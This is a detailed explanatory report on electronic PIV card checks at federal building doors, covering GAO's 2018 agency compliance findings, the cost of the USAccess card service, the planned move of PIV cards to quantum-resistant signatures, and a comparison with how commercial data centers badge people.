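GSA and its testing contractor told GAO that a system must confirm each card's validity with the issuer every 18 hours or refuse entry. That is stricter than the 24-hour refresh Ferraiolo and colleagues recommend.

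Manufacturers told GAO that the new tests had greatly reduced equipment faults and were worth their cost. Companies with approved products benefit from a rule that excludes their competitors, but officials at the agencies buying the equipment told GAO the same thing.

Approval covers the configuration that the laboratory tested, but one Homeland Security official said that most agencies add new readers and a validation system to their existing equipment and then customize the configuration. Buying every part from the list therefore does not guarantee that the installed system complies. GSA also lists approved integrators, the companies that install the equipment and connect it to an agency's network, and had 25 on its list in November 2018.

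### Five agencies in 2018

GAO's 2018 review is the most detailed public account of agencies' progress. GAO conducted it from October 2017 to December 2018. It chose five civilian agencies, mainly ones with many buildings across the country, and asked what each had bought since end-to-end testing began. It also interviewed OMB, GSA, seven equipment manufacturers, five integrators and several industry organizations.

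| Agency | What officials reported |
|---|---|
| General Services Administration | About 340 non-courthouse buildings: 70 met the requirements, 90 met them in part, and the rest did not |
| Environmental Protection Agency | None of 72 facilities met the latest requirements |
| Transportation Security Administration | 139 of 625 facilities had upgrades, but none of the 139 fully complied |
| Coast Guard | None of 1,400 facilities fully complied; four locations had begun installing approved systems |
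| Bureau of Prisons | Approved equipment at headquarters and six regional offices, but no such systems at prisons |

GAO got these numbers from officials and documents and did not test doors. It warned that its results for five agencies cannot be generalized to the whole government. The five included GSA, which runs the testing program and might be expected to lead, but only about a fifth of GSA's non-courthouse buildings complied.

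Facilities that did not comply were in very different situations. All 72 of the Environmental Protection Agency's facilities met an earlier version of the standard, and the agency had bought approved equipment for them, but officials said the 2013 changes required complete systems that GSA had tested end to end. Such a building might have readers that accept PIV cards but be unable to authenticate visitors from other agencies.

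The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had a similar gap. Its officials said the 139 upgraded facilities lacked only the ability to carry out secure checks across agencies, including recognizing cards that any agency had revoked. Until TSA added this capability, which it planned to do in fiscal year 2019, its doors could keep accepting a visitor's card after another agency had revoked it.

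The Bureau of Prisons left its prisons out for a different reason. Officers there inspect identification and control every gate, and the bureau argued that a PIV card should not open a door automatically because the holder might be acting under duress. The risk of duress is a sound reason to keep an officer at the gate but a weaker reason not to check the card electronically, because the officer could still control the lock afterward. GAO took no position on whether the prisons should comply.

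### Reasons for the delay

Officials at most of the five agencies said cost was an obstacle, and some called the upgrades an expensive unfunded mandate. TSA expected to spend about $73 million over five years, including $51 million on new systems, and said it received no additional funds for the work. The $73 million averages about $117,000 per facility across all 625 facilities, though the cost must vary greatly between small and large offices.

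OMB staff told GAO that agencies had had 13 years to replace their systems, and that the problem might be training and planning.

Agencies could have spread the cost over many budgets by replacing worn-out equipment with approved products from 2005 onward. But an agency that did so promptly could find in 2013 that it needed to upgrade again, as the Environmental Protection Agency's experience shows. OMB's criticism applies better to the Coast Guard, which had identified 53 priority facilities but had no formal plan for upgrading its systems and did not track purchases systematically.

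Some of the people GAO interviewed said that connecting new equipment to an existing system could cost more than replacing the whole system. Integration problems had delayed TSA's new equipment, and only one TSA region had joined the Department of Homeland Security's agency-wide network.

Agencies were also unsure how to buy the systems. GSA negotiates government-wide contracts called schedules, and at the time Schedule 70 covered information technology while Schedule 84 covered physical security equipment. Electronic doors fit both categories. OMB wanted agencies to use Schedule 70, which required GSA's testing for access equipment, but GSA officials said in September 2018 that either schedule was acceptable. Schedule 84 did not require the tests, so a manufacturer could pay for them and then lose a sale to a competitor that had skipped them. Agencies bear little of the blame for the confusion,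 since OMB and GSA could have resolved it between themselves.

Officials at two agencies were reluctant to network their door systems more widely because they feared new security risks. Other federal officials called the concern unfounded. That seems too strong, since a connection that carries revocation data could also give an attacker a way into the system. Agencies cannot check for revocation without that connection, so they need to protect it.

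Most of the manufacturers and integrators said that contracting officers often didn't understand the requirements, and so could choose an unqualified installer and end up with a badly configured system. These companies had an interest in discouraging cheaper rivals, but OMB staff also thought agencies might need to know more about the rules.

GAO had already given several of these explanations in its 2011 review, when it attributed uneven progress to low priority, lack of funding and agencies' doubts about whether they could trust one another's cards. It made recommendations to nine agencies, including OMB. The continued complaints about funding suggest that few agencies had made physical access a high enough priority to pay for it from their own budgets.

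The government lacked a count of compliant buildings, and GAO found that neither OMB nor GSA collected data on agencies' progress. Cost does not explain this, because collecting the data would cost far less than replacing the equipment. OMB reviewed door systems only in agencies' ordinary budget submissions. GSA did not track the systems in about 8,000 leased buildings, where tenants were generally responsible for them.

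### What is known since 2018

GAO recommended that OMB establish a government-wide baseline and monitor progress against it, and that the Interagency Security Committee study the obstacles and develop ways to address them.

The committee published a best-practice guide on facility access in 2020, and GAO closed that recommendation as implemented without requiring evidence that agencies had converted more doors. The recommendation to OMB was still open in May 2026, when GAO was waiting for OMB to report on its status. More than seven years after the review, GAO had not confirmed that OMB had a baseline, so the 2018 figures cannot be used to estimate what share of doors across the government check PIV cards electronically.

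Military bases had a similar gap in oversight. The Army, Navy and Marine Corps did not monitor the use of electronic access systems at more than 100 installations, according to another GAO audit covered in Roll Call's *US military bases lack digital security oversight, audit finds* (2019).

The most relevant recent audit is the GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Is Not Consistently Addressing Deficient Security Fixtures at GSA-Controlled Facilities* (2026). One of its two aims was to determine whether GSA had installed systems that electronically authenticate PIV cards at every active entry point. Auditors visited buildings in five metropolitan areas between March and October 2024.

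The answer is not public because the inspector general removed the details from the published version of the audit to protect the buildings. That version also omits the number of buildings visited. The auditors did not choose the buildings at random from GSA's 8,621 facilities, so even the full results would not give a national rate.

According to the published findings, security equipment in general goes unrepaired or uninstalled partly because GSA staff were not consistently carrying out their security duties. One building manager told the auditors that "GSA never manages security in buildings." Lack of money was another cause, and the auditors consistently found deficiencies where the tenants on a building's Facility Security Committee had voted against the funding.

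The inspector general recommended that GSA assess deficient equipment nationwide, plan how to fix it, and work with OMB on a steady source of funding if it could not find the money. GSA agreed. It had also ordered its offices in September 2024 to replace or update noncompliant access systems.

New card readers would not fix problems with cardholder records. In an evaluation of contractor cards, the GSA Office of Inspector General found that three of GSA's 11 regions gave some long-term contractors ordinary building badges, although GSA policy called for PIV cards. The system that held contractors' records was also unreliable. GSA needs those records to know whether a contractor is still active, has passed a background investigation and has an unexpired card. Errors can leave departed contractors with access, and GAO found a similar problem with people who had left the Department of Homeland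 Security.

GSA was also making poor use of the data from its card readers. The readers recorded 32,179 failed attempts to enter its facilities over two years ending in February 2022, or about 44 a day, according to FedScoop's *GSA failed to monitor PIV access card data effectively says watchdog*. Many could have been harmless, such as an expired card or an employee at the wrong door, but GSA could not tell those from attempted intrusions without examining them.

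None of these audits counted the doors that still use the CHUID method, which NIST banned in 2022. GAO's 2018 figures predate the ban and do not separate doors by authentication method. The 90 GSA buildings that only partly met the requirements used PIV cards, but a door can read a PIV card without testing the card's private key. An agency has to check how each system is configured to find out whether it has removed the CHUID method.

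Where badges are not checked electronically, a guard may be the only control. Lori Rectanus, who directed GAO's 2018 review, told Security Management that guards who admit someone based on a badge "don't really know that I'm still working for this organization." Guards also cannot tell from the badge whether the person is allowed into a particular part of the building.

### USAccess and the cost of issuing cards

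Many civilian agencies use USAccess, a shared service that GSA runs, instead of building their own card-issuing systems. GSA started USAccess in 2007, and it had issued more than 1.2 million cards by October 2025 (Collins, 2025). It then managed about 600,000 cards, according to Biometric Update's *GSA awards $177 million contract to modernize federal identity system*.

GSA received four offers to supply the next version, USAccess 2.0, and chose XTec, an access-system manufacturer that GAO had interviewed in 2018. The October 2025 order is worth up to $177.2 million over ten years, and the program has 105 participating agencies, according to Washington Technology's *XTec wins $177M identity, credential tech contract* (2025).

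HigherGov, which compiles federal procurement records, lists a November 2025 stop-work order on the USAccess 2.0 contract. GSA has since confirmed its choice of XTec, according to *GSA reaffirms XTec for $238M USAccess 2.0 federal credentialing contract* (Kimery, 2026). The contract now has a potential value of about $237.6 million and runs to June 2036.

If GSA spends the full amount of the XTec order over ten years and the number of cards stays near 600,000, the order will cost about $40 per card per year, or roughly $24 million a year for more than 100 agencies. TSA alone estimated in 2018 that it needed over $14 million a year for its doors. The comparison is rough because the XTec order does not cover every cost of issuing a card, but it helps explain why agencies issued most of their cards long before they finished equipping their doors. They could share one issuing service, but each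 had to pay for equipment in its own buildings.

In June 2019, the GSA Office of Inspector General issued an alert about security vulnerabilities in the USAccess computer systems and weaknesses in how GSA administered them. Because agencies share USAccess, a serious compromise could affect buildings at all its customer agencies, including buildings with fully compliant doors.

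## Putting quantum-resistant keys on the PIV card

PKI-CAK and PKI-AUTH both rely on RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, which a powerful enough quantum computer could break. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, knew of no such computer but told agencies that one might arrive in the coming decade. Agencies that have only just converted their doors to PIV cards will therefore have to change the keys on the cards and the equipment that checks them. The new keys will use post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary chips and relies on mathematical problems that researchers believe a quantum computer cannot solve.

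### What a forger could do

In the toy version of RSA, the chemist's public key was 33 and 3 and her private key was 7. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can find the 7. Subtracting one from each factor and multiplying the results gives 2 × 10 = 20. The private key is the number that, multiplied by 3, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20, and 3 × 7 = 21. No publicly known method can factor the 617-digit number on a real card with ordinary computers in a practical time. Shor's algorithm could do so on a quantum computer, and a version of it also works against elliptic-curve keys.

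The chemist's public key is in a certificate that any reader can obtain without her PIN. A forger who worked out the matching private key could make a card that answers every challenge just as hers does. PKI-AUTH would fail too, because a forged card could sign without asking for a PIN. The chemist would still have her own card, so she would have no missing card to report.

Breaking an issuer's key would do more damage. A certificate forged with a real issuer's private key would pass path validation, which stopped the impostor in the earlier example because the door did not trust the phony certification authority. The forger could also sign a record that pairs the chemist's identifier with the forger's own fingerprint, so a door that checks three factors could accept an impostor on all three. The issuer could not revoke certificates it did not know about. Agencies would have to stop trusting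 the issuer's key, which would lock out everyone whose card depends on it.

The access list still offers some protection, because the forger needs the identifier of someone with permission to enter. Registering cards in advance also helps. If the laboratory has stored the chemist's certificate, it tests any card presented as hers against the stored public key, and a forged certificate with a different key fails. The system loses this protection if it automatically reads a new certificate from the card whenever the stored one doesn't work.

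Door controllers also rely on signatures, typically accepting a software update only if the manufacturer has signed it. According to *The Post-Quantum Gap the PACS Industry Has Not Closed* (2026), a commentator's essay on access control systems, a forger with a manufacturer's signing key could target every controller that trusts that key. Controllers last 10 to 15 years, according to the essay, so one installed in 2026 could remain in use until some time between 2036 and 2041.

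### Why old recordings matter less at a door

Public discussion of quantum computers often focuses on "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which an adversary records encrypted data today to decrypt once a quantum computer can do so. President Trump gave this threat as one reason for *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), the executive order that sets the federal deadlines.

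Someone who records the exchange between the chemist's card and her laboratory door in 2026 cannot replay it later to open the door, because the door sends a new challenge each time. Someone who breaks her key in 2035 could forge signatures from then on, but could use them only at doors that still accept the old key.

A recording can still expose data. In OCC-AUTH, the reader sends the card a template of the live fingerprint over a channel that uses elliptic-curve cryptography. An eavesdropper who recorded that exchange might decrypt it years later, when the chemist's fingerprints will still be the same. An eavesdropper might also record email encrypted to the key management key on her card and decrypt it later.

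### NIST's working drafts

On June 12, 2026, NIST published its first proposals for a quantum-resistant PIV card. NIST's *Working Drafts* (2026) describes updates to the two parts of the card specification that cover the card's data and commands, and to the list of permitted algorithms. NIST calls them "preliminary working materials, not formal public drafts", so manufacturers cannot yet treat the details as settled. The page for the new algorithm list, *Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Sizes for Personal Identity Verification* (2026), gives no closing date for comments.

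The drafts add two algorithms, ML-DSA and ML-KEM. ML-DSA produces digital signatures, so it matters more for door access. ML-KEM lets two parties establish a shared secret key, for example to encrypt email. Both rely on math problems that are hard to solve about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

NIST proposes a "dual-stack" card, which stores the new keys and certificates in separate containers alongside the existing ones. An upgraded door could use ML-DSA to authenticate the card, while an older door could keep using RSA. Agencies could then replace cards and upgrade doors at different times.

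However, a dual-stack card does not protect a door that still accepts the old keys. A forger who could break RSA would make a card with only an RSA key. Vought tells agencies to make sure they can configure devices to use only acceptable algorithms, but a door that rejects RSA also rejects every visitor whose card has no ML-DSA key.

PIV cards stay valid for years, so the move to quantum-resistant keys will be slow. If issuers started putting ML-DSA keys on every new card on January 1, 2028, a card issued the day before could remain valid until the end of 2033. Retiring the CHUID authentication method took longer than those six years.

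In an overview published with the drafts, NIST lists seven gaps in the current specifications.

| Gap | What NIST would need to do |
|---|---|
| Algorithms and key types | Approve ML-DSA and ML-KEM for particular PIV keys and assign identifiers to them |
| Card commands | Extend the existing commands to generate the new keys and use them |
| Public-key formats | Define a more general format, because the present ones fit only RSA and elliptic curves |
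| Data containers | Add places for the new certificates, with rules on who can read them |
| Certificates and signed records | Allow ML-DSA signatures and ML-KEM public keys |
| Authentication and key establishment | Define the new challenge-and-response checks, including card authentication "if that functionality is determined to be in scope" |
| Secure messaging | Redesign the encrypted channel between card and reader, possibly at a later stage |

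The condition in the sixth row matters most for buildings because PKI-CAK performs card authentication. If NIST leaves out card authentication, PKI-CAK will keep using RSA or elliptic-curve keys. A gate that needed a quantum-resistant check would then have to use the PIV Authentication key, so people who now hold their cards to a reader would have to insert them and type a PIN. The protected radio channel would not fully solve this because it depends on secure messaging, which NIST may postpone.

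### Larger signatures over a slow radio link

ML-DSA signatures are much larger than the ones they replace. Regenscheid (2026), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography Update on NIST Standard/Guidelines*, lists a 2,420-byte signature and a 1,312-byte public key for ML-DSA-44, the smallest version. The same slide lists an elliptic-curve P-256 signature at 256 bytes, which appears to be an error, because the signature consists of two 32-byte numbers, 64 bytes in total.

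Contactless cards can communicate at 106 kilobits per second, and faster cards and readers can reach 848. An ML-DSA-44 signature is 2,420 bytes, or 19,360 bits, so sending it at the 106-kilobit rate takes about 0.183 seconds.

| Signature | Bytes | Transfer at 106 kbit/s | Transfer at 848 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 | 64 | 5 ms | 0.6 ms |
| RSA, 2,048-bit | 256 | 19 ms | 2.4 ms |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 183 ms | 23 ms |
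| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | 349 ms | 44 ms |

A card that the site has not registered must also send its certificate. If the issuer also uses ML-DSA-44, the certificate contains at least a 1,312-byte public key and a 2,420-byte signature. Including the response to the challenge, the card sends at least 6,152 bytes in total, which takes 464 ms at the lower speed and 58 ms at the higher one. Registration cuts the data sent by more than half because the system already has the certificate.

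These figures cover only the bare transfer. The chip also has to calculate the signature using power from the reader, and the protocol adds overhead. If the card sends its response in 256-byte blocks, an ML-DSA-44 signature needs ten of them, and the reader has to request each block after the first. Regenscheid describes post-quantum algorithms as comparable in speed to common ones, but that is a general statement about many kinds of equipment, not a measurement of a card at a door.

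At some sites, the cable between the reader and the controller will cause more delay than the radio link between the card and the reader. An ML-DSA-44 signature would take about two seconds to cross a serial line that carries 9,600 bits per second. The reader could verify the signature itself instead of sending it, but replacing the slow wiring would be safer.

SLH-DSA, the other signature method that NIST has standardized, is a poor fit for cards because its signatures are so large. Vought puts them at tens of kilobytes, and even a 10,000-byte signature would take about three quarters of a second to send at 106 kbit/s. Vought also mentions FALCON, which NIST may recommend later. GSA describes FALCON as compact and suitable for constrained devices, but NIST has not included it in the PIV drafts.

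SYM-CAK, the shared-key check, would resist attack by a quantum computer better than PKI-CAK, because quantum methods weaken symmetric cryptography much less than public-key cryptography. However, NIST has already deprecated SYM-CAK, and Vought advises agencies to avoid protocols based on symmetric keys.

### What GSA has tried

GSA has already put post-quantum keys on cards. Dan Pomeroy, a GSA deputy associate administrator, described the work at a conference on November 17, 2026. According to CyberScoop's *GSA says post-quantum work on PIV cards shows new encryption can work* (2026), GSA's technologists ran the new algorithms on the card's chip and issued new credentials. They also built the supporting policies, certifications and hardware for protecting keys. Pomeroy said quantum-resistant credentials "are achievable with the cards we have today". He did not mention door readers in the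 remarks CyberScoop reported.

GSA's *Shatterproof Digital Identity* (2025), a draft report, describes an experiment with the identity company Unifyia. The chip manufacturer NXP supplied test firmware that let an existing smart card use Dilithium, the algorithm from which NIST developed ML-DSA. GSA enrolled six users, one for each configuration. Pomeroy may have been describing later work, so the experiment's limits may not apply to everything GSA has done.

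Issuing a card took about two minutes with the smallest version of Dilithium and three to four minutes with the two larger versions. It took about two and a half minutes with 3,072-bit RSA keys, so the new keys did not make issuance much slower. The Dilithium cards also signed documents, and Unifyia's platform verified the signatures.

GSA could not test whether the cards could authenticate anyone, because neither Windows nor macOS supported the algorithms and no suitable middleware existed. The equipment list includes no door reader or controller. The experiment showed that an existing chip can hold the new keys and sign with them, which a card must do to authenticate at a door. It did not measure how long signing takes or test whether the chip can sign using only the power it draws from a reader's radio signal.

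GSA also labels one of the tested algorithms, Ed25519, as "hybrid". Regenscheid lists Ed25519's signature family as vulnerable to quantum computers, so the Ed25519 results are not evidence about quantum-resistant cards.

Kelley (2026), in *GSA begins quantum security efforts for digital and physical systems*, reported on August 24 that GSA was expanding a physical security testing program to support the government's migration. Vought had written in June that GSA was working with interested agencies to test physical and computer access systems that are ready for post-quantum cryptography. The most useful result would be how long a lock takes to open after a card is presented, using the new signature and a reader already on the Approved Products List.

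Manufacturers will also have to supply the equipment. *The Post-Quantum Gap the PACS Industry Has Not Closed* found that, as of April 2026, no major North American supplier of access cards had announced a post-quantum product. It also found no published plan by any leading controller manufacturer to use quantum-resistant signatures on software updates. The paper is one commentator's survey of public announcements, and companies may have had unannounced work under way.

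### The deadlines for 2030 and 2031

CyberScoop described the executive order as moving the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030. The text of the order is narrower. Trump signed it on June 22, 2026, and directed the Office of Management and Budget to set two deadlines:

- December 31, 2030, for key establishment, which ML-KEM provides
- December 31, 2031, for digital signatures, which ML-DSA provides

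A door reader that tests a card's private key uses digital signatures, so the 2031 date applies. The earlier date for key establishment makes sense because an adversary can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it later, but cannot yet forge a signature.

Both dates apply only to high value assets, which agencies designate under a separate policy, and to high impact systems, where a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do the most serious harm. They exclude national security systems. If the chemist's agency rates her campus's door system "high", the system must use quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. If not, it may fall into the last phase that Vought set out two days after the order, which runs to 2035.

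Vought also asks agencies to prioritize other especially vulnerable systems. The examples include public-key systems for "logical" access control, meaning computer logins, but not door systems, although the same card and the same kind of key may serve both. An agency that upgrades its cards for computer logins by 2031 could therefore still have doors that test only the old keys.

NIST's 2024 draft transition plan proposed deprecating RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2030 and disallowing them after 2035. NIST published the final report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), in October 2026, and Vought requires agencies to align their plans with it.

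Agencies had 120 days from Vought's memorandum, until October 22, to submit those plans. Two weeks before that deadline, FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026) reported that GAO had audited 24 agencies and found that none had fully addressed the post-quantum practices GAO selected. Carrying out the order also depends on funding from Congress. Lack of money already delayed agencies' conversion to PIV doors, and it could easily delay this work too.

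An agency buying equipment now can reduce the later cost by asking whether the supplier can add ML-DSA to the readers and controllers through a software update, and whether those devices have enough memory and bandwidth for the larger signatures. Some cards may still need early replacement, because a card issued in December 2026 can expire as late as December 2032, a year after the signature deadline.

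### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

The deadlines assume that the threat comes from a future quantum computer, but on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a different kind of threat. They said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased AI models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing software bugs would not remove them.

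The companies reported the findings to the US government and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They also said the findings are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, which includes ML-DSA and ML-KEM. Both companies now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) presents the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

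The companies did not name any affected algorithm. Their statement does not mention RSA-2048, which many PIV cards use, or P-256, the elliptic-curve alternative. The weaknesses probably concern some kind of public-key cryptography, since that is what the post-quantum standards replace, but that category includes many methods that PIV cards do not use, so it is not yet clear whether the findings affect the cards.

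If the affected algorithm is one that PIV cards use, agencies may have to replace keys before NIST finishes the new card specification. If only one of RSA and P-256 is affected, agencies could move some cards to the other, because the current rules allow both. Each agency would first need to know which algorithm each of its cards and issuers uses.

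## How commercial data centers badge people, compared with PIV

Suppose the chemist's laboratory outgrows its server hall and rents space in a commercial data center. Her PIV card would probably not open any door there. The operator would give her its own badge and could use almost any badge technology, because the audits its customers rely on do not require a card that resists copying.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) run data centers for their own equipment and mainly admit their own staff and contractors. Colocation companies such as Equinix rent space to many customers, who install their own servers and send their own people to maintain them.

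### Who approves access, and how long it lasts

AWS employees who need to enter a data center must apply, give a business reason and name the layer of the building they need to reach, according to AWS's *Data Center Controls*. Authorized staff review the request, and any access they grant has an end date, after which AWS revokes it even if the person still works there. An approved AWS employee must apply on behalf of an outside contractor. Employees who come routinely get permissions based on their jobs, and an area access manager regularly reviews the list of these employees, according to AWS's *Perimeter Layer*.

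Microsoft tracks access requests in a ticketing system. Its datacenter management team approves access for a limited time and renews it only if the business need remains.

At an Equinix site, the laboratory would make the decision. Equinix's *Platform Security* explains that an administrator at the customer company grants and removes access through an online portal. The administrator can let the chemist enter without an escort and separately allow her to bring guests or remove equipment without a ticket. This makes sense because Equinix has no good way to judge who at the laboratory needs to touch its servers. Every tenant therefore relies on the other tenants' administrators to choose carefully whom they let into the building.

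For a technician who comes only once, the administrator schedules a "work visit". *Visiting an IBX* (Equinix's term for its data centers) requires the name on the ticket to match the technician's government identification. The technician cannot enter the security lobby more than an hour before the scheduled start. If Equinix issues an access card for the visit, the technician returns it at the end and security staff erase it.

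Operators also revoke access that people no longer need. AWS does this automatically when its human resources system shows that an employee has left. Microsoft removes access immediately when someone leaves or changes jobs, and checks every quarter that each person on the access list still needs it. An Equinix employee posting as API_User told customers on the company's forum about six years ago, in *SecurityAccess vs Work Visit*, that the portal requests removal of a user's access by default when a customer deactivates that user.

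That default does not help if the laboratory forgets to deactivate someone. Under Equinix's *Entering and Exiting an IBX*, access also lapses if a person does not check in at any site for 365 days, but this would not stop a former employee who kept visiting.

### What people present at the doors

A person needs two-factor authentication, including a biometric, to get past the entrance of a Microsoft data center. Highly sensitive areas require two-factor authentication again. Guards use a full-body metal detector to screen everyone entering or leaving the server floor, and people may bring in only approved devices.

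AWS staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice to reach the server floor, according to AWS's *Nitro System security in context*. They must also badge out of each server room. A site that records exits can tell whether someone has left since their last check and needs to be checked again. EdgeCore, which operates data centers for large tenants, uses exit records for "anti-passback" alarms, which typically go off when someone uses the same badge to enter twice without badging out in between.

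Google uses badge readers at every access point. At some security layers, a person then steps into a "circle lock", a tubular doorway that holds one person, checks the badge and scans the eyes. Google employee Wong (2020), in *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center*, describes the lock as a defense against tailgating. Google's *Protecting the world's data with industry-leading security* specifies iris scans for building access and "multiple authentication factors" for the server floor, without naming them.

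On her first visit to an Equinix site, the chemist would show a QR code from the portal and a government photo ID. Security staff would then enroll her biometrics, take her photograph and issue a proximity card, which she would hold near a reader. If the guard accepted her PIV card as the photo ID, its chip would not be used.

How many factors she would prove on later visits is less clear. Equinix requires at least two factors, "such as biometrics and a proximity card", for everyone who enters. Under its visitor instructions, permanent badge holders pass the turnstiles with the badge "and/or" a biometric. For two sites that adopted the standard procedures in May 2026, Equinix's *DB1 and DB9 data centres access* (2026) lists only a QR code and a proximity card for later visits. NIST would count both as something she has, so together they would prove one factor. The instructions may leave out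 a biometric reader farther inside, so a customer who needs two different kinds of proof would have to ask Equinix.

Operators treat guests more strictly. An Equinix cardholder with permission to bring guests can sign in up to five at a time, and each gets a name badge that doesn't unlock anything. Visitors to Microsoft's data centers must sign a non-disclosure agreement, get management approval before arriving, and stay with an escort. Their sticky badges expire automatically within 24 hours.

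### Cards and phones

None of these operators publishes enough to show how hard its badges are to copy. They do not name the card model or say whether the reader tests a secret key and who holds such keys. Equinix's term "proximity card" is ambiguous because security companies often use it for older cards that send a fixed number, but people also use it loosely for any contactless card.

Many modern commercial smart cards resist copying. NXP's MIFARE DESFire cards, for example, can prove that they hold a secret symmetric key, much as a PIV card does in SYM-CAK. The reader or controller needs the same key, or a master key from which it can calculate each card's key. A thief who stole the master key could imitate every card that depends on it. The operator therefore has to protect its keys at every site, and a customer cannot judge how well it does so without knowing where the keys are stored.

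Copying a badge matters less if the door also checks a biometric against the operator's own records. Someone with a copy of the chemist's badge would still need her eye or hand. An operator can accurately advertise this as "two-factor authentication" even if the badge is easy to copy, but the badge number then works more like a user name than proof of identity, and nearly all the security comes from the biometric.

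Some data centers also use visitors' phones to control entry. Equinix emails or texts each visitor a unique QR code, and its app lets people check in without the kiosk. Visitors can print or forward the code, so it is weak evidence of who is holding it. The guard's comparison of the photo ID with the visitor list is stronger evidence of identity. EdgeConneX, another data center company, gives each visitor a permanent PIN and can text a second code, valid for only 60 seconds, for the inner entrance. That code is better evidence that the visitor has the enrolled phone, but EdgeConneX warns that text messages do not always arrive.

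### What an auditor checks

Customers cannot usually inspect an operator's door system, so they rely on outside audits. Three are common.

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, measured against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criterion for physical access requires the company to restrict entry to authorized people. An auditor normally looks at how the company grants, removes and reviews access. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

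ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. *A.7.2 Physical Entry*, a guide by the IT provider Globalmicro, says the standard's control on physical entry requires organizations to restrict secure areas to authorized people. A company seeking certification lists the controls it has chosen in a "statement of applicability." Equinix (2023) cites documents such as its physical security policies and employee handbook as evidence in its statement. Auditors can test whether staff follow those policies, but Equinix wrote them itself.

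FedRAMP, the federal program that assesses cloud services before agencies use them, draws on NIST's catalog of security controls, SP 800-53. The catalog's physical and environmental (PE) family covers physical access. PE-2 requires the operator to keep an approved list of people with access, issue them credentials, review the list regularly, and remove anyone who no longer needs access. PE-3 requires the operator to verify each person's authorization at the entrance, keep entry records, escort visitors where necessary, and control keys. Other PE controls cover monitoring and visitor records.

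NIST's discussion of PE-2 mentions both ID badges and smart cards, and lets each organization decide how strong they must be, consistent with the laws and directives that apply to it. For a federal agency, those include President Bush's 2004 directive, which led to the PIV card. A private operator has no such directive for its own staff, so under PE-2 it can choose another badge.

NIST covers whether systems accept PIV cards in a separate family of identification and authentication controls. For a cloud provider, those controls mainly affect federal users who log in to the service. An optional addition covers PIV-I cards from non-federal issuers and also applies to doors. However, the text in myctrl.tools' *Acceptance Of Piv-I Credentials* requires only that the organization accept credentials that meet its own policy.

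Suppose an operator pairs a hand scanner with badges that send a fixed number. An auditor picks 25 people from the access list and finds an approved request for each, then picks ten people who have left and finds that the operator removed their access the same day. At the server room, the auditor watches staff badge in one at a time and sees the door refuse a badge that lacks permission. The site can pass all of these tests even if its badges can be copied, because the auditor never tries a copied badge.

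AWS allows outside auditors to test electronic access control devices, observe entrances and review camera footage, depending on the audit program. Microsoft lists "Datacenter physical access mechanisms" among the controls its SOC auditors examine. It labels this control PE-4, using its own numbering rather than NIST's. Neither company publishes the test procedure, so a customer would need to read the audit report to learn whether anyone tried a copied badge.

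These audits do examine something that the PIV standard leaves to each agency: whether the access list is accurate.

### PIV and commercial practice compared

| | PIV in federal buildings | Commercial data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | In-person identity check and at least a Tier 1 background investigation, which may still be open | No common minimum; customers choose their own staff at colocation sites |
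| Card technology | Open standard with public-key checks | Usually unpublished |
| Who holds the keys | The card holds the private key; the door needs only the public key | Usually unpublished; with symmetric keys, the operator or its supplier also holds secrets |
| Revocation speed | Up to 18 hours after a report, plus up to 24 for a cached status; local removal can be immediate | "Immediately" at Microsoft for people who leave or transfer; automatic at AWS |
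| Factors at the innermost door | Three in total for an Exclusion area, some of which may come from outer doors | Typically two or more, often including a biometric |
| Acceptance across organizations | Any agency can authenticate the card, then decide whether to admit the holder | Normally only the operator's own sites |
| Product testing | GSA tests complete systems in a laboratory | The operator chooses; no common approved list |
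| Review of access rights | Required by general federal controls, at intervals each agency sets | Quarterly at Microsoft; at Equinix, access lapses after a year without a visit |
| Evidence of actual performance | Public audits that found large gaps, with some details removed | Audit reports, often available only to customers; few public results |

The commercial operators' main advantage is that one organization often controls the whole process. AWS, for example, employs the person, approves the work, issues the badge and runs the door, so it can connect all four. If a technician has a ticket to replace a disk on Tuesday afternoon, the system can refuse their badge on Wednesday. A central system can also remove a badge's rights at all the operator's sites within minutes, although none of these companies publishes a measured time.

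Such a system still depends on its network. Microsoft has physical security systems at hundreds of locations and designed many of them to work independently when necessary. A site that lost its connection could miss an access removal, as a disconnected PIV controller can. Slow reporting can also delay removal. EdgeCore requires people to report a lost badge immediately, and at the latest by the end of their shift. On a shift ending at 17:00, a badge lost at 09:00 could therefore work for eight hours before the final reporting deadline.

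Federal agencies could adopt most of the commercial practices without changing the PIV card. For example, a laboratory could give a chemist's card access for one afternoon, or remove that access as soon as she changes jobs. The difficulty is keeping the records accurate, as GSA's inspector general found with contractors.

PIV has the advantage when people from different organizations have to trust one another's cards. An agency that authenticates another agency's card knows the minimum investigation the issuer must have started. Outsiders can also examine the card's design for flaws, which they cannot do with an unnamed badge. However, PIV changes more slowly because manufacturers must get their cards through government testing. In 2025, Biometric Update reported that a new card from Idemia was the first addition to the approved PIV card list in four years.

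GAO's 2018 review found the gaps in federal buildings, but no comparable public audit exists for commercial data centers. Equinix runs unannounced intrusion tests at its sites but does not publish how often the testers get in. The poor results for federal buildings are therefore not evidence that commercial sites do better.

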